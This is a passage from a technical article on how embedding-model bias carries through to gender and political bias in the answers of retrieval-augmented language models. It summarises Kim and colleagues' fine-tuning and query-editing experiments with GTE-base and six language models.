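where *E*ᵦ is the embedder bias, *L*ᵦ is the language model's bias without any document, *s* is how strongly the answers follow the documents, and ε covers other effects, such as irrelevant documents. To test this, they fine-tuned a small embedding model, GTE-base, to favour documents about women to different degrees. They connected 20 of the resulting versions to each of six language models. In all six, the system's bias rose in a straight line with the embedder's.

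For gender, this is unsurprising, because if the language model usually takes its answer from the document, the gender balance of the answers has to follow that of the documents. The more useful result is the embedder bias needed for balanced answers. With Llama 405B it was 0.32, so the search had to favour women to offset the language model's bias towards men. The original embedder had a bias of −0.25, and the whole system had a bias of −0.64. A straight line through these two points gives a system bias of −0.36 for an embedder with no bias, or 68% men if every answer names one man or one woman.

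The embedder that cancelled the system's bias was usually biased in the opposite direction, but not always. In a second task, about political views, cancelling the bias with Gemma 27B required an embedder with a bias of −0.22, the same direction as the original embedder's −0.43.

Kim and colleagues did not report probe scores for their embedders. Their training rewarded the models for separating documents about women from documents about men, which could well have made gender easier to extract. If so, a probe would make the embedder that balanced the answers look more biased than the original.

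Another of their experiments separates the gender information a probe can extract from the search results more clearly. They left GTE-base unchanged and edited only the queries, multiplying each query's component along the embedding of the word "female" by a factor of up to 3. As the factor grew, the search returned more documents about women, and the answers shifted in the same direction. The document vectors did not change, so a probe trained on them would have scored the same at every setting.

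This is close to changing *c* alone. It is imprecise, because the word "female" has associations besides gender, and it made ordinary search worse. On standard retrieval benchmarks, the score for the top result fell from 0.526 to 0.419 at the setting that balanced the answers for most of the language models. Fine-tuning achieved the same balance with almost no loss in search performance.
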